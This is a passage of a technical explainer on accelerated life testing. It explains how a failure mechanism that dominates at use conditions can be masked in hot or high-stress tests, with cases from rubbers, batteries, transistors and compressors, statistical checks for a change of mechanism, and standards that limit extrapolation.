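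The slope of the plot at any temperature is the average of the two activation energies, weighted by each mechanism's share of the total rate. In this example, it is 1.07 eV at 150 °C and 0.45 eV at 55 °C. Cooling always increases the share of the mechanism with the lower activation energy, so the line flattens towards the use level and a straight extrapolation overestimates life. B overtakes A at 93 °C, 32 degrees below the lowest test temperature.

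Testing for 100 hours at 150 °C is equivalent to 71 years of use at 55 °C for A, but only 100 days for B.

Masking can also mislead engineers trying to improve a product. Suppose they redesign the device so that A runs ten times more slowly. The new version lasts seven times as long as the old one in the test at 150 °C, but only 7 percent longer in use at 55 °C.

If the two mechanisms leave different marks, inspecting the failed units may reveal B. With 20 failures at each test temperature, about four of the 60 should come from B. Engineers could easily dismiss these as stray defects, although B will cause 93 percent of the failures in service.

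The same thing happens with voltage or load when two mechanisms have different exponents in the inverse power law. If the exponents are 12 and 4, halving the voltage slows one mechanism by a factor of 4,096 and the other by only 16. A well-known case is plastic gas pipe, which bursts at high pressure but cracks slowly at low pressure.

### Rubbers and plastics

Polymers provide some of the best evidence of masking, because researchers have followed their ageing close to room temperature. *Accelerated aging and lifetime prediction* (Celina, Gillen and Assink, 2005) reviews cases in which Arrhenius plots bend, and reports that the sum of two Arrhenius rates fitted the data for some rubbers very well. In polypropylene, two ageing processes contribute equally at about 83 °C. The process that dominates above that temperature has an activation energy between 1.11 and 1.62 eV, and the one that dominates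 below it between 0.36 and 0.52 eV. With those values, extrapolating the high-temperature line to 25 °C would overestimate life by a factor of at least 40 and possibly nearly 3,000.

Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States have one set of results that took more than 23 years to collect. Gillen, Bernstein and Celina (2017), in *Prediction of Elastomer Lifetime*, describe how the laboratory began ageing a chloroprene rubber, used as a cable jacket, in ovens at 70 to 121 °C in about January 1979. It kept spare samples on hand at about 24 °C. Staff stretched some of these until they broke in 1998, and others in 2002. The oven results gave an activation energy of 0.92 eV, but between the ovens and room temperature it was only 0.74 eV. This reduced the predicted time until the rubber would break at 50 percent stretch from 96 years to 36. (The 36 years are still an extrapolation,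 though only in time, since the oldest samples were 23.6 years old.)

Few laboratories can wait that long. The Sandia researchers found a faster method. They measure how much oxygen a sample consumes, because oxidation causes most of the damage when polymers age in air. They seal the sample in a container with a known amount of oxygen and later measure how much is left. The method can detect an uptake of about 0.01 percent of the sample's mass per year. Serious damage typically requires an uptake of 0.6 to 3.2 percent, so the researchers can measure ageing at temperatures where the material would last for 70 years.

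For example, a nitrile rubber at 23 °C took up about 0.025 percent of its mass in oxygen per year. In the ovens, an uptake of about 2.2 percent reduced the stretch at which it broke from 570 to 100 percent. At the room-temperature rate, the rubber would need about 90 years to take up that much oxygen.

The method works only if a given amount of oxidation does the same damage at every temperature. The researchers can check this in the hotter part of the range, where they measure both oxygen uptake and mechanical properties. Uptake and mechanical degradation generally speed up by the same factor there. At lower temperatures, they have to assume the relationship holds. The method would also miss any damage that doesn't consume oxygen.

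Gillen and colleagues report lower activation energies at lower temperatures in most of the materials they review:

| Material | Activation energy at higher temperatures | At lower temperatures |
|---|---|---|
| Chloroprene cable jacket | 0.92 eV | 0.74 eV |
| Nitrile rubber | 0.93 eV | 0.83 eV |
| Chlorosulfonated polyethylene cable jackets | 1.11 eV | 0.94 eV |
| EPDM rubber seal | 1.22 eV | 0.85 eV |
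| Nylon | 0.99 eV | 0.31 eV |

The effect on predicted life depends on how far the data are extrapolated as well as how much the activation energy drops. For the seal made of EPDM, a synthetic rubber, oven tests at 111 to 155 °C gave a predicted life of 55,000 years at 25 °C. Oxygen measurements down to 52 °C showed the lower activation energy of 0.85 eV. If that value held down to 25 °C, the seal would last about 2,500 years, so the error makes no practical difference. The error is more worrying for nylon, whose activation energy changes at around 100 °C. Extrapolating from there to 37 °C with the higher value would overestimate nylon's life by a factor of about 75.

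The nitrile rubber also shows why consistent test results are not enough. Between 64.5 and 125 °C, its loss of stretch followed the same curve at every temperature, but faster at higher temperatures. Gillen and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that the same chemistry dominated throughout the test. But below that range, the activation energy dropped slightly. The carbon dioxide released by the rubber suggests that the chemistry changed gradually, since it equaled about 7 percent of the oxygen consumed at 96 °C but only 1.5 percent at 23 °C.

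The most convincing case concerns two commercial butyl rubber O-rings, one made by Parker and one by Burke, because researchers could check their predictions against parts from the field. They estimated how long each O-ring would take to lose half its sealing force at 23 °C.

| O-ring | Prediction from oven tests | Prediction with oxygen measurements | Permanent deformation after 16 to 22 years in use |
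|---|---|---|---|
| Burke | 150 years | 16 years | about 50% |
| Parker | 63 years | 50 years | about 10% |

The last column gives the share of the original squeeze that the rings did not recover, which increases as the sealing force declines. An engineer choosing between the two materials from the oven tests would have picked the Burke rubber, which actually aged much faster. It degraded sooner than the Parker rubber in the hottest tests, but its steeper Arrhenius line (1.09 eV against 0.83) made it look better when extrapolated to room temperature.

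Not every polymer behaves this way. In tests of two cross-linked polyolefins, plastics used to insulate cables, the activation energy of one fell from 1.40 to 1.02 eV, while that of the other stayed at 0.75 eV. Engineers therefore can't apply a standard correction to every material and need measurements at lower temperatures. Gillen and colleagues point out that engineers can use these measurements to make a better prediction without knowing which reaction has taken over.

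### When oxygen or moisture runs short

A hot test can also hide a failure mechanism by limiting the supply of a reactant. Oxygen enters rubber from the surface, and in a hot oven the outer layers may use it up before it reaches the middle. The middle then hardly oxidises, although over decades at room temperature it would oxidise as much as the surface.

Gillen and colleagues estimate the greatest thickness at which a sheet exposed to air on both sides still undergoes at least 90 percent of the oxidation it would with plenty of oxygen throughout:

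L₉₀ ≈ √(2pP/φ)

Here p is the pressure of the surrounding oxygen, P is the permeability of the rubber to oxygen, and φ is the rate at which each unit volume of rubber consumes oxygen. The 2 is typical for rubbers ageing in air. Heat increases consumption much more than permeability, so the limit shrinks as the oven gets hotter. For the nitrile rubber it is 2.2 millimetres at 80 °C and 0.7 at 125 °C. The samples were about 2 millimetres thick. Those aged at 80 °C hardened fairly evenly, while those at 125 °C hardened mostly near the surface. For rubber that lasts 70 years at room temperature, the limit is between about 6 and 38 millimetres, so most parts oxidise all the way through.

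Whether this spoils the test depends on what engineers measure. Stretch at break is often unaffected, because cracks start in the hardened surface and run through the rest. Sealing force depends on the whole cross-section, so it falls too slowly in a thick sample with little oxygen inside. If engineers multiply the life of such a sample by an acceleration factor from a handbook, they will overestimate life in use. If they fit a line to several hot tests, they may underestimate it, because oxygen shortage lengthens life most at the highest temperature and makes the line too shallow. The Sandia researchers avoided both errors with the Parker rubber by testing discs 2 millimetres across instead of 14.7.

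Ovens can also remove moisture. When an oven heats room air from 25 °C to 85 °C without adding water, the relative humidity falls from 50 percent to about 3 percent. Corrosion and other mechanisms that need damp may then almost stop. Gillen and colleagues recommend comparing tests at the same relative humidity. They analyzed a polyurethane sealing compound that turned from a solid back into a liquid in damp heat. The Arrhenius lines at four humidities were parallel, with an activation energy of about 0.92 eV.

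But adding moisture doesn't guarantee that a test will show the right mechanism. Above about 50 °C, nylon in saturated air deteriorates mainly because water attacks it. Attack by water has a higher activation energy than oxidation, so Gillen and colleagues expect oxidation to take over at lower temperatures. A hot, damp test would measure the attack by water and miss the oxidation that determines how long nylon lasts in a cool, damp place.

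### Lithium-ion cells

Cooling still lengthens the life of the polymers, though by less than the hot tests suggest. It can shorten the life of lithium-ion cells, which age in two ways. A layer of reaction products grows on the surface of the negative electrode and uses up lithium, and it grows faster in heat. When a cell charges in the cold, lithium ions may be unable to enter the electrode fast enough, so some settle on its surface as metal, which is called lithium plating. Growth of the surface layer is the main cause of aging above about 25 °C and plating is the main cause below it, although the exact temperature depends on the cell and how fast it charges.

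A single Arrhenius line cannot describe both surface-layer growth and plating. Suppose the surface layer has an activation energy of 0.5 eV and plating −0.5 eV, and that both do equal damage at 25 °C. Tests at 45 and 60 °C would give an apparent activation energy of 0.46 eV, because plating contributes little at those temperatures. The line would predict that a cell at 0 °C lasts 16 times as long as one at 45 °C. It would actually last only 0.6 times as long, so the predicted ratio would be 26 times the true one. More tests above 45 °C would not reveal the error.

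In a test of 32 battery cells at 10, 25, 45 and 60 °C, the eight cells at 60 °C aged steadily for about 250 charging cycles, then began to lose capacity much faster, probably because a different aging mechanism had taken over. The liquid electrolyte also becomes unstable above about 60 °C, which limits how far engineers can raise the temperature. To estimate a battery's life in a car kept outdoors in winter, they have to test it separately in the cold and use a separate life-stress relation for those conditions.

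### Mechanisms that heat does not speed up

Hot-electron damage in transistors, for which Pecht lists an activation energy of −0.06 eV, also gets worse in the cold. Suppose that in a test at 125 °C it runs at 5 percent of the rate of the main mechanism, which has an activation energy of 0.7 eV. In use at 55 °C, the main mechanism is 78 times slower and the hot-electron damage is 1.45 times as fast as in the test, so the hot-electron damage now runs more than five times as fast as the main mechanism. The device lasts 12 times as long in use as in the test, but an engineer who assumes 0.7 eV throughout would predict 78 times.

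Because the activation energy is so small, temperature is the wrong stress to use to accelerate hot-electron damage. Even at −40 °C, the damage would be only about 3.5 times as fast as at 125 °C. Engineers instead have to raise the voltage, which gives the electrons more energy.

Running a product more often can also hide a failure mechanism if the damage occurs while the product is idle, as when a snow plough rusts in its shed. Meeker and colleagues list ignoring idle time as a pitfall.

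### The refrigerator compressors

In the 1980s, General Electric (GE) put a new compressor into its refrigerators. According to Magaziner and Patinkin (1989), in *Cold Competition*, its engineers had designed it to cost less than a Japanese one, but it required finer tolerances than any manufacturer had ever achieved in mass production. In a chapter on product testing, Priest and Sanchez describe what appears to be the same project without naming the company. The company wanted the new refrigerator as soon as possible, and the compressor needed parts made from metal powder, which the company had never produced.

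In 1987 rotary compressors began to lock up in customers' homes, and both GE and the Japanese company Matsushita had massive recalls (Woo and O'Neal, 2006, *Reliability Design of the Newly Designed Reciprocating Compressor for a Refrigerator*). Sludge had formed in the oil and blocked the capillary tube, a narrow pipe that lowers the refrigerant's pressure before it reaches the cold side. The sludge contained metal from the crankshaft, one of the parts made from powder.

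A compressor test could easily miss a failure like this, although the recalls alone do not prove that an accelerated test did. If engineers run the compressor on its own, there is no capillary tube to block. If they connect the whole cooling circuit but run it for only a few weeks, too little sludge may build up, unless the higher stress speeds up sludge formation as much as wear. Testing the whole circuit also has drawbacks, since Meeker and colleagues list accelerated life tests of whole systems as a pitfall.

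In a later project, one failure hid another. Woo (an engineer at Samsung) and O'Neal tested a different type of compressor in a complete cooling circuit. They raised the pressure difference across it from 13 to 30 kilograms per square centimetre and its temperature from 90 to 120 °C. Assuming that life is inversely proportional to the square of the pressure difference and that the activation energy is 0.56 eV, they calculated acceleration factors of 5.3 for pressure and 3.9 for heat, which combine to 20.9.

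In the first round, one of 20 compressors failed by 8,687 cycles because a valve broke in the same place as in compressors returned by customers. The engineers changed the valve's material and the shape of the plate it struck. In the second round, three of 30 failed by 17,000 cycles, and the engineers traced the cause to a scratched crankshaft. The first round had ended too early to show that problem. After they hardened the crankshaft with heat treatment, 30 compressors ran for 29,000 cycles without a failure.

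Woo and O'Neal calculated that the time until 1 percent of compressors fail had risen from 1.5 years to 12.9. But this calculation applies the acceleration factor of 20.9 to whatever fails next, and the last round of testing could not show what that would be. At 98 cycles a day, the heaviest use they considered, the 29,000 test cycles represent 17 years of use if pressure and heat accelerate the failure mechanism as assumed, but less than ten months if neither accelerates it. In the second case, a fault that takes two years to develop would have gone undetected in the test and reached customers.

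## How engineers detect a change of mechanism

Engineers look for a change of mechanism by examining failed parts and by checking the test data for patterns that a single mechanism is unlikely to produce. Both kinds of evidence come almost entirely from the stress levels at which units failed, although the mechanism may change at lower stresses.

The two-mechanism device described earlier is a useful test case for each check because we know the right answer. Mechanism A (1.1 eV) causes nearly all the failures in tests at 125, 150 and 175 °C, but mechanism B (0.4 eV) causes most failures at the use level of 55 °C.

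### Examining failed parts

The most direct check is to take failed test units apart and compare them with units that failed in service. Engineers look at where the part broke, what the broken surface looks like and what chemical residues are on it. Damage that appears only in the test units suggests a mechanism that occurs only at high stress, and damage that appears only in the field units suggests one that was masked in the test. In Woo and O'Neal's compressor test, the damage to the broken valve matched the damage found in field failures.

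A new product has no field failures to compare with those seen in testing. The first units returned tend to be the weakest, so engineers may learn little from them about how the rest will wear out.

A masked mechanism also causes few of the failures in the test. Suppose A and B cause separate failures and leave different marks. If B causes a share p of the failures at some temperature, the chance of finding at least one B failure by opening n failed units is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95 percent chance, engineers would have to open about 20 units that failed at 125 °C, 60 at 150 °C or 175 at 175 °C. Failures at the lowest stress are the most likely to reveal B, but they take the longest to obtain.

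Taking failed units apart is slow and expensive, so laboratories often examine only a few. *Strategic Failure Analysis in Resource-constrained Reliability Testing* proposes choosing them in stages. Engineers determine the cause of failure for a small number of units, update their estimates for each mechanism, and use these to decide which units to examine next. This approach makes better use of the available failures, but it can't provide an example of a mechanism that hasn't yet caused a failure.

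### Comparing the spread of lives

If higher stress only speeds up the existing failure mechanism, it shortens every unit's life by the same factor and leaves the shape parameter unchanged. Engineers can check this on a probability plot, which graphs the share of units that have failed against time, using scales that make a Weibull or lognormal distribution a straight line. The line's slope depends on the shape parameter, so raising the stress should shift the line sideways without changing its slope. Lines that are clearly not parallel suggest that the mechanism may have changed.

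Lines fitted to a few failures are never exactly parallel, so engineers need a way to judge how much difference chance could produce. NIST's *Likelihood ratio tests* describes a general method, which compares two fits to the same data. In one, every stress level has its own shape parameter, and in the other all levels share one. Both fits let each level have its own typical life. If L₁ is the highest likelihood without the restriction and L₀ the highest with it, the test statistic is

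Λ = −2 ln(L₀/L₁)

The restricted fit can never be better than the unrestricted fit, so Λ is zero or more, and a large value is evidence against a common shape. If the shapes are equal, Λ approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of stress levels minus one. With two levels and equal shapes, Λ exceeds 3.84 about 5 percent of the time.

With censored data, a computer has to find the two likelihoods. If every unit fails and the lives are lognormal, the statistic reduces to

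Λ = N ln s₀² − Σ nᵢ ln sᵢ²

Here nᵢ is the number of units at level i, and N is the total. The quantity sᵢ² is the average squared distance of log life from the mean at that level, and s₀² is the same average over all units, each measured from its own level's mean.

Here is an invented test of 12 units:

| Temperature | Failure times (hours) | s² | s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 °C | 210, 390, 560, 800, 1,150, 1,500 | 0.437 | 0.66 |
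| 150 °C | 62, 79, 95, 110, 131, 168 | 0.106 | 0.33 |

The combined variance, s₀², is 0.272. The statistic is therefore

Λ = 12 ln 0.272 − 6 ln 0.437 − 6 ln 0.106 ≈ 2.8

This Λ is below 3.84, so the test does not reject a common shape, even though the spread at 120 °C is twice that at 150 °C. If the shapes were the same, Λ would be at least this large about 9 percent of the time by the chi-square approximation, and about 15 percent by an exact calculation. With the same two spreads, the engineers would have needed nine units at each temperature for Λ to pass 3.84.

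ReliaSoft's *Additional Tools* works through a similar test with 17 failures at about 133, 143 and 153 °C. The statistic is 0.481, far below the 4.61 needed to reject a common shape at the 10 percent level. But shape estimates from about six failures each are imprecise, and two of them must differ by a factor of about 2.4 before chance is an unlikely explanation. The test also uses only stress levels with at least two exact failure times. For Device-A, it would exclude the 30 units at the use temperature of 10 °C, because none failed.

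### Why the shape parameter can mislead

Another ReliaSoft page, *Likelihood Ratio Test*, says that a common shape parameter confirms that units will fail in the same manner at different stress levels. This is too strong, because the shapes can be exactly equal even when the mechanism changes. Suppose mechanisms A and B each cause failures at a constant hazard. Their hazards add up to a constant, so lives follow a Weibull distribution with a shape parameter of exactly 1 at every temperature. The lines on the probability plot are then parallel from 175 °C, where A causes 98 percent of failures, to 55 °C, where B causes 93 percent, so comparing shapes would not reveal the change however many units were tested.

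The same thing happens whenever two independent mechanisms have Weibull lives with the same shape parameter. The shape describes how widely lives vary, and quite different processes can produce the same variation. *Interval Estimation of the Common Shape Parameter and Coefficient of Variation* (2026), which develops methods for comparing several Weibull populations, notes that analysts still commonly treat a shared shape as a sign of a shared mechanism.

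Shapes can also differ when the mechanism stays the same. The fatigue lives of metal specimens vary more at low loads, even when every specimen fails by cracking. The equipment can add variation too. If the temperature in a 150 °C oven varies from shelf to shelf with a standard deviation of 3 °C, this alone would raise the spread of log life from 0.33 to 0.39 for a mechanism with an activation energy of 1.1 eV.

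Unequal numbers of failures can cause another false alarm. *Interval Estimation of the Common Shape Parameter and Coefficient of Variation* points out that the usual maximum likelihood estimate of a common Weibull shape is highly biased. For a single group in which all units fail, the estimate is on average about 16 percent too high with 10 units and 7 percent with 20. An engineer who compares a small group with a large one may therefore see a difference in shape that does not exist.

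A difference in shape is still worth investigating. Whatever its cause, it means that one acceleration factor will not fit both early and late failures, and engineers can use it to choose which units to take apart.

### Looking for a bend in the line

With three or more stress levels, engineers can check whether typical life follows a straight line on the appropriate scales. If life at a middle level falls well off the line through the outer two, the mechanism may have changed, but the direction of the bend does not identify the cause. An Arrhenius line that is steeper at high temperatures may mean that a mechanism that occurs only at high stress has appeared at the top of the range, or that a mechanism that matters in use is beginning to appear at the bottom. A line that is shallower at high temperatures may mean that the samples ran short of oxygen in the hot oven. The wrong life-stress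 relation can also bend the line when the mechanism has not changed, as may have happened with the mylar-polyurethane insulation.

The more serious weakness is that a dangerous bend can be too small to see. For the two-mechanism device, let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the average log lives at 125, 150 and 175 °C. On the reciprocal temperature scale, 150 °C is slightly closer to 175 than to 125, so the departure from a straight line is

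d = y₂ − (0.47y₁ + 0.53y₃)

The true value of d is 0.033, so a typical unit at 150 °C lasts about 3 percent longer than the line through the other two levels implies.

To see how many units it takes to detect this, suppose that log life has a standard deviation of 0.5 and that n units fail at each temperature. Each average has a variance of 0.25/n. Adding the weighted variances as before gives the standard error of d:

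0.5 × √[(1 + 0.47² + 0.53²)/n] = 0.61/√n

For d to equal two standard errors, √n has to be about 37, so engineers need about 1,400 units at each temperature. With that many, they would have about a 50 percent chance of detecting the bend. For an 80 percent chance, they would need about 2,700 at each temperature.

With a more realistic 20 units at each level, the standard error is 0.14, four times the departure. The check would indicate a bend in 5.7 percent of such tests, compared with 5 percent if the line were straight. The check is reliable only for much larger departures, since a middle level has to be about 30 percent off the line to reach two standard errors.

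Testing at lower stress helps much more than testing more units. If the engineers used 100, 125 and 175 °C instead, the middle level would be about 18 percent off the line, and 55 units at each temperature would be enough to make that gap two standard errors. But a typical unit lasts about five months at 100 °C, compared with 25 days at 125 °C, and the last units would take even longer to fail.

The example supports Escobar and Meeker's warning that test data have "very little power" to reveal faults in a model. They add that tests at stress levels close to the use level typically give no useful diagnostic information. Here the bend is almost invisible between 125 and 175 °C, and B becomes dominant at 93 °C, where the engineers have no data.

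NIST also describes a likelihood-ratio test that checks for equal spread and a straight Arrhenius line together. With three temperatures, the unrestricted lognormal model has six constants (a median and a spread for each temperature), while the Arrhenius model has three. If the test rejects the Arrhenius model, engineers still have to find out which assumption failed.

### Checking the fit when stress rises during the test

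In a step-stress test, engineers raise the stress on the same units partway through. This produces failures quickly but makes the model harder to check, because each unit accumulates damage at both stress levels. *Checking the Cumulative Exposure Model* (Martín, 2026) develops better ways to test the model's fit when engineers inspect units only at intervals.

The usual method, Pearson's chi-square test, compares the observed and expected failures in each interval but ignores the order of the intervals. A wrong life distribution tends to produce small errors in the same direction over several intervals in a row. Martín's tests add up the differences over time, so these errors accumulate. In simulations with 200 units, the true Weibull shape parameter was 1.4 and the fitted model assumed 1. Pearson's test rejected the wrong model about 18 percent of the time, and the best of the new tests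 still rejected it only about 28 percent of the time.

Martín also applies the tests to data from an earlier experiment on 64 miniature light bulbs designed for 2 volts. The bulbs ran at 2.25 volts for 96 hours and then at 2.44 volts until hour 140, by which time 53 had failed. The model, which assumed a constant hazard at each voltage, predicted 5.6 failures in the first 12 hours, but there were none. The new test gave a p-value of 0.08 and Pearson's gave 0.15, so neither rejected the model at the usual 5 percent level.

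A hazard that rises with age could explain the missing early failures. However, in separate constant-voltage tests of the same type of bulb, the first failure came within 4 hours, so their absence here may have been peculiar to this sample. The step-stress data were not enough to tell which explanation was right.

Martín's tests also could not check the life-stress relation, because there were only two voltages. The estimated mean lives were 131.6 hours at 2.25 volts and 46.5 hours at 2.44. Extrapolating to 2 volts gives about 600 hours with the inverse power law and 520 hours with an exponential formula. Both formulas pass the tests equally well, because they make identical predictions at the two tested voltages.

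### Comparing the activation energy with known values

Engineers who have identified a failure mechanism can compare the activation energy from their test with published values for that mechanism. If the failed parts show corrosion but the fitted energy is far outside the published range for corrosion of that material, something is wrong with either the diagnosis or the data.

Comparing a test's activation energy with published values works best when the published range is narrow. Pecht's values for electromigration vary so widely that engineers could rule out hardly any result unless they could match the metal and its coating. Different mechanisms can also have similar activation energies, so a matching value does not identify the mechanism.

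The two-mechanism device passes the check easily. Data from its three test temperatures give an estimated activation energy of 1.06 eV, and with 20 units at each temperature, a 95 percent interval would run from about 0.96 to 1.16 eV. An engineer who knew that mechanism A has an activation energy of 1.1 eV would conclude that A caused the failures. That is correct for the test, but it does not show which mechanism will cause failures at 55 °C.

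A mixture of two mechanisms can look like a third. Near 93 °C, where A and B run at equal rates, the slope of the Arrhenius plot corresponds to an activation energy of 0.75 eV, halfway between theirs. Engineers who tested around that temperature might think this supports the common default of 0.7 eV, although neither mechanism has an activation energy near that value.

### Rescaling degradation curves

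When engineers can measure gradual damage, they can compare whole curves of damage over time instead of single failure times. Gillen and colleagues describe time-temperature superposition, in which engineers first choose a reference temperature. For each other temperature, they multiply the times by a constant, called the shift factor, that brings the curve as close as possible to the reference curve. If heat has only sped up the same process, the shifted curves should all coincide.

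For the nitrile rubber mentioned earlier, the reference temperature was 64.5 °C and the shift factors were 3.7 at 80 °C and 130 at 125 °C. One day at 125 °C therefore did as much damage as 130 days at 64.5 °C. The shift factors fell on a straight line in an Arrhenius plot.

The method can detect changes that a single failure time would miss. Gillen and colleagues compare two rubber cable insulations made by Anaconda, tested between about 100 and 140 °C. The curves for one coincided, while those for the other clearly changed shape with temperature. In a cross-linked polyolefin made by Brandrex, the curves at 99 and 109 °C coincided, but those at 125 and 151.5 °C looked quite different. The plastic's main melting point is about 115 °C, so the two hotter tests had aged a partly melted material.

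Escobar and Meeker give a mathematical reason why a mixture of processes should change the curves. Suppose two reactions each contribute half of the eventual damage. The amount of damage at time t, as a share of the total, is

D(t) = ½(1 − exp(−r₁t)) + ½(1 − exp(−r₂t))

where r₁ and r₂ are the reaction rates. If both rates are 1 per year in use, and heat multiplies the first by 20 and the second by 5, the acceleration factor depends on how much damage engineers wait for. It is about 12 for the first 10 percent of the damage, 11 for 50 percent and 7 for 90 percent. No single shift factor can make the two curves coincide. But engineers who stopped measuring at 50 percent would see only a small mismatch, which ordinary variation between samples could hide.

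Curves can also fail to coincide when the mechanism has not changed. For the nitrile rubber, Gillen and colleagues used the same samples and shift factors for stretch at break and tensile strength, but only the stretch curves matched. The strength curves did not match because the hot samples were short of oxygen inside, which distorts strength but hardly affects stretch.

Another example comes from *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* (2026), which models bias temperature instability, a gradual shift in the voltage at which a transistor switches. In the model, a higher test voltage speeds up the shift and also increases its final size in proportion to the square root of the voltage. At 20 percent higher voltage, the curve levels off nearly 10 percent higher, and rescaling time cannot remove that difference even though the mechanism is the same.

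Recent statistical methods apply the same idea to random fluctuations as well as average damage. Suppose a resistor's value drifts at an average rate m, with random fluctuations whose variance grows at a rate v. If higher stress only speeds up the process by a factor AF, it multiplies both m and v by AF, and their ratio m/v stays constant. If the average drift in a test became 20 times as fast but the variance grew only 8 times as fast, the mechanism may have changed.

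*Equivalence analysis of accelerated degradation mechanism based on stochastic degradation models* derives conditions of this kind and tests them statistically, without examining the parts physically or chemically. *Mechanism equivalence analysis for accelerated degradation tests* extends them to a broader family of random processes. These conditions are necessary for a common mechanism but not sufficient, since two different mechanisms could have the same ratio of drift to variance. Like the other checks, they compare only the tested stress levels.

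Engineers who know that the mechanism changes can include the change in the model. *Reliability Modeling of Single-Sided Aluminized Polyimide Films during Storage* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a metal-coated plastic film whose degradation mechanism changes with stress. Such a model can use data from both sides of the change, whereas an ordinary life-stress relation would require engineers to discard the data from one side. The model still needs enough data from the side that includes the use level.

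### Using different tests for different mechanisms

Engineers who know which mechanisms to expect can design a separate test to provoke each one. Reliability engineers have proposed this for microchips, instead of the usual single test at high temperature and voltage. A hot test with a high current provokes electromigration, and a cold test at high voltage provokes hot-electron damage, which heat does not accelerate. Engineers then calculate how much each mechanism contributes in normal use and add up the failure rates, as JEDEC recommends.

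Suppose a chip can fail by a heat-driven mechanism or by hot-electron damage, each with a constant failure rate. Two tests have these acceleration factors and results:

| Test | Factor for heat-driven mechanism | Factor for hot-electron damage | Failures per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hot, normal voltage | 100 | 0.7 | 203.5 |
| Cold, high voltage | 0.1 | 200 | 1,000.2 |

Let h and e be the failure rates in normal use for the heat-driven mechanism and the hot-electron damage. The results give two equations:

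100h + 0.7e = 203.5

0.1h + 200e = 1,000.2

The solution is h = 2 and e = 5, so the total is 7 failures per million hours of use. If the engineers had run only the hot test and divided its failure rate by 100, they would have estimated about 2 and missed the mechanism that causes most of the failures.

The two tests have to affect the mechanisms very differently. Suppose both tests were hot, with factors of 100 and 10 in the first and 50 and 6 in the second. The same chip would fail at rates of 250 and 130 per million hours. If chance made the second result 10 percent too high, the equations would give e = 18 instead of 5. In the original pair of tests, a 10 percent error in the cold result would raise e only to 5.5.

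The method also depends on knowing every acceleration factor in the table. To measure them, engineers must vary temperature and voltage separately for each mechanism, and those measurements involve the same extrapolation as any other accelerated test. The method also assumes a constant failure rate, which is a poor assumption for parts that wear out.

Some combinations of stress are unusable because another mechanism destroys the chip first. *Adaptive Sequential Test Planning for Multi-Mechanism Reliability Qualification* simulates tests meant to measure bias temperature instability without causing electromigration or gate-oxide breakdown. For each of those two mechanisms, the planning program divides the time spent under each condition by the expected life under that condition, then adds the results. If a chip spends 100 hours under a condition that would destroy it in 400 hours, and 50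 hours under one that would destroy it in 100, the total is 0.75. The chip fails when the total for either mechanism exceeds 1, so the program has to choose conditions that reveal bias temperature instability before that happens.

Engineers who solve for two unknown rates using two tests always get an exact solution, even if a third mechanism caused some of the failures. They can guard against this by running more tests than the number of mechanisms they have listed and checking whether one set of rates fits all the results. An extra test would expose an unlisted mechanism only if it accelerated that mechanism enough to cause failures, and engineers have to choose the test's conditions without knowing what the mechanism is.

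## Rules that limit how far a result may be extrapolated

A change in failure mechanism can go undetected by every check on the test data, so engineers also limit how far they extrapolate. Escobar and Meeker quote R. A. Evans's 1991 view that acceleration factors of 10 "are not unreasonable", but that much larger ones tend to be "figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". The Arrhenius formula gives an exact answer for any temperature, but that answer is irrelevant if another mechanism causes the failures at that temperature.

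The limit of ten is a rule of thumb, and engineers often exceed it. The acceleration factor for Device-A between 80 and 10 °C was 164, and Analog Devices uses a factor of 77 for its chips.

### How a limit reduces the error

Suppose engineers calculate an acceleration factor F from an assumed activation energy, but the true energy is only a fraction r of it. The true factor is then Fʳ, and the estimated life is too long by a factor of

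F/Fʳ = F^(1 − r)

The same formula applies to a wrong exponent in the inverse power law.

| Calculated factor | Overestimate if the true energy is 80% of the assumed one | If it is 50% | If heat has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 times | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 100 | 2.5 times | 10 times | 100 times |
| 250 | 3.0 times | 16 times | 250 times |
| 1,000 | 4.0 times | 32 times | 1,000 times |

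The last column is normally the worst case. If milder conditions never make a product fail sooner, its life in use is at least as long as its life in the test, so the estimate can be at most F times too long. This bound does not hold for lithium plating and other mechanisms that get worse in the cold, or for any cause of failure that the test leaves out.

A shorter extrapolation also makes errors easier to notice. For the two-mechanism device, extrapolating from 125 °C to 55 °C multiplies the measured life by about 730 and gives an estimate nine times too long. To limit the calculated factor to 10, the engineers would have to test at about 77 °C. The line from the hotter tests predicts that a typical unit would last five years at that temperature, but it would fail after 1.8 years, so the engineers would know that something had changed. Even if they ignored the discrepancy and multiplied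 1.8 years by 10, their estimate would be only about three times too long.

### Limits in published standards

Standards for electrical insulation and plastics limit extrapolation mainly through the choice of test temperatures and times. The 2025 edition of IEC 60216-1, a standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, covers how to measure how well insulating materials withstand heat (IEC, 2025). Engineers age samples at several temperatures and calculate a temperature index, the temperature at which the material would last for a chosen time, normally 20,000 hours (about 2.3 years).

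The 1998 edition of ISO 2578, a related standard for plastics, called for tests at three or more temperatures (ISO, 1998). Samples had to take at least 5,000 hours to reach the chosen level of damage at the lowest temperature, and at least 100 hours at the highest. If the target life is 20,000 hours, engineers therefore extrapolate to no more than four times the duration of their longest test. For a material with an activation energy of 1 eV and a lowest test temperature of 150 °C, a factor of four corresponds to extrapolating about 20 °C below that temperature.

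ISO also advised a correlation coefficient of at least 0.95 when engineers use only three temperatures. This adds little protection, since data from the two-mechanism device would have a coefficient of about 0.9999. The 5,000-hour minimum gives more protection, because engineers must collect data closer to the use level to meet it.

The IEC method is valid only if engineers expect no transition in the material, such as melting, within the temperature range they study. The cross-linked polyolefin that partly melted between 109 and 125 °C would not meet this condition, however short the extrapolation.

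Engineers can avoid some of the extrapolation by comparing a new material with a familiar one. They age both under identical conditions and calculate a relative temperature index for the new one. IEC (2022) covers this method in another part of the standard, along with guidance for judging a material after a fixed time at one temperature, which requires no extrapolation. A comparison is most useful when the familiar material has a long service record, but engineers must still assume that heat affects both materials similarly.

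### The limit for Swedish nuclear plants

The owners of Sweden's nuclear plants want to run them for up to 80 years, and the plastic and rubber in cables and seals must still work in an accident at the end of that time. The plants' shared rules cap the acceleration factor for heat ageing at 250. If engineers do not know a material's activation energy, they must assume 0.8 eV.

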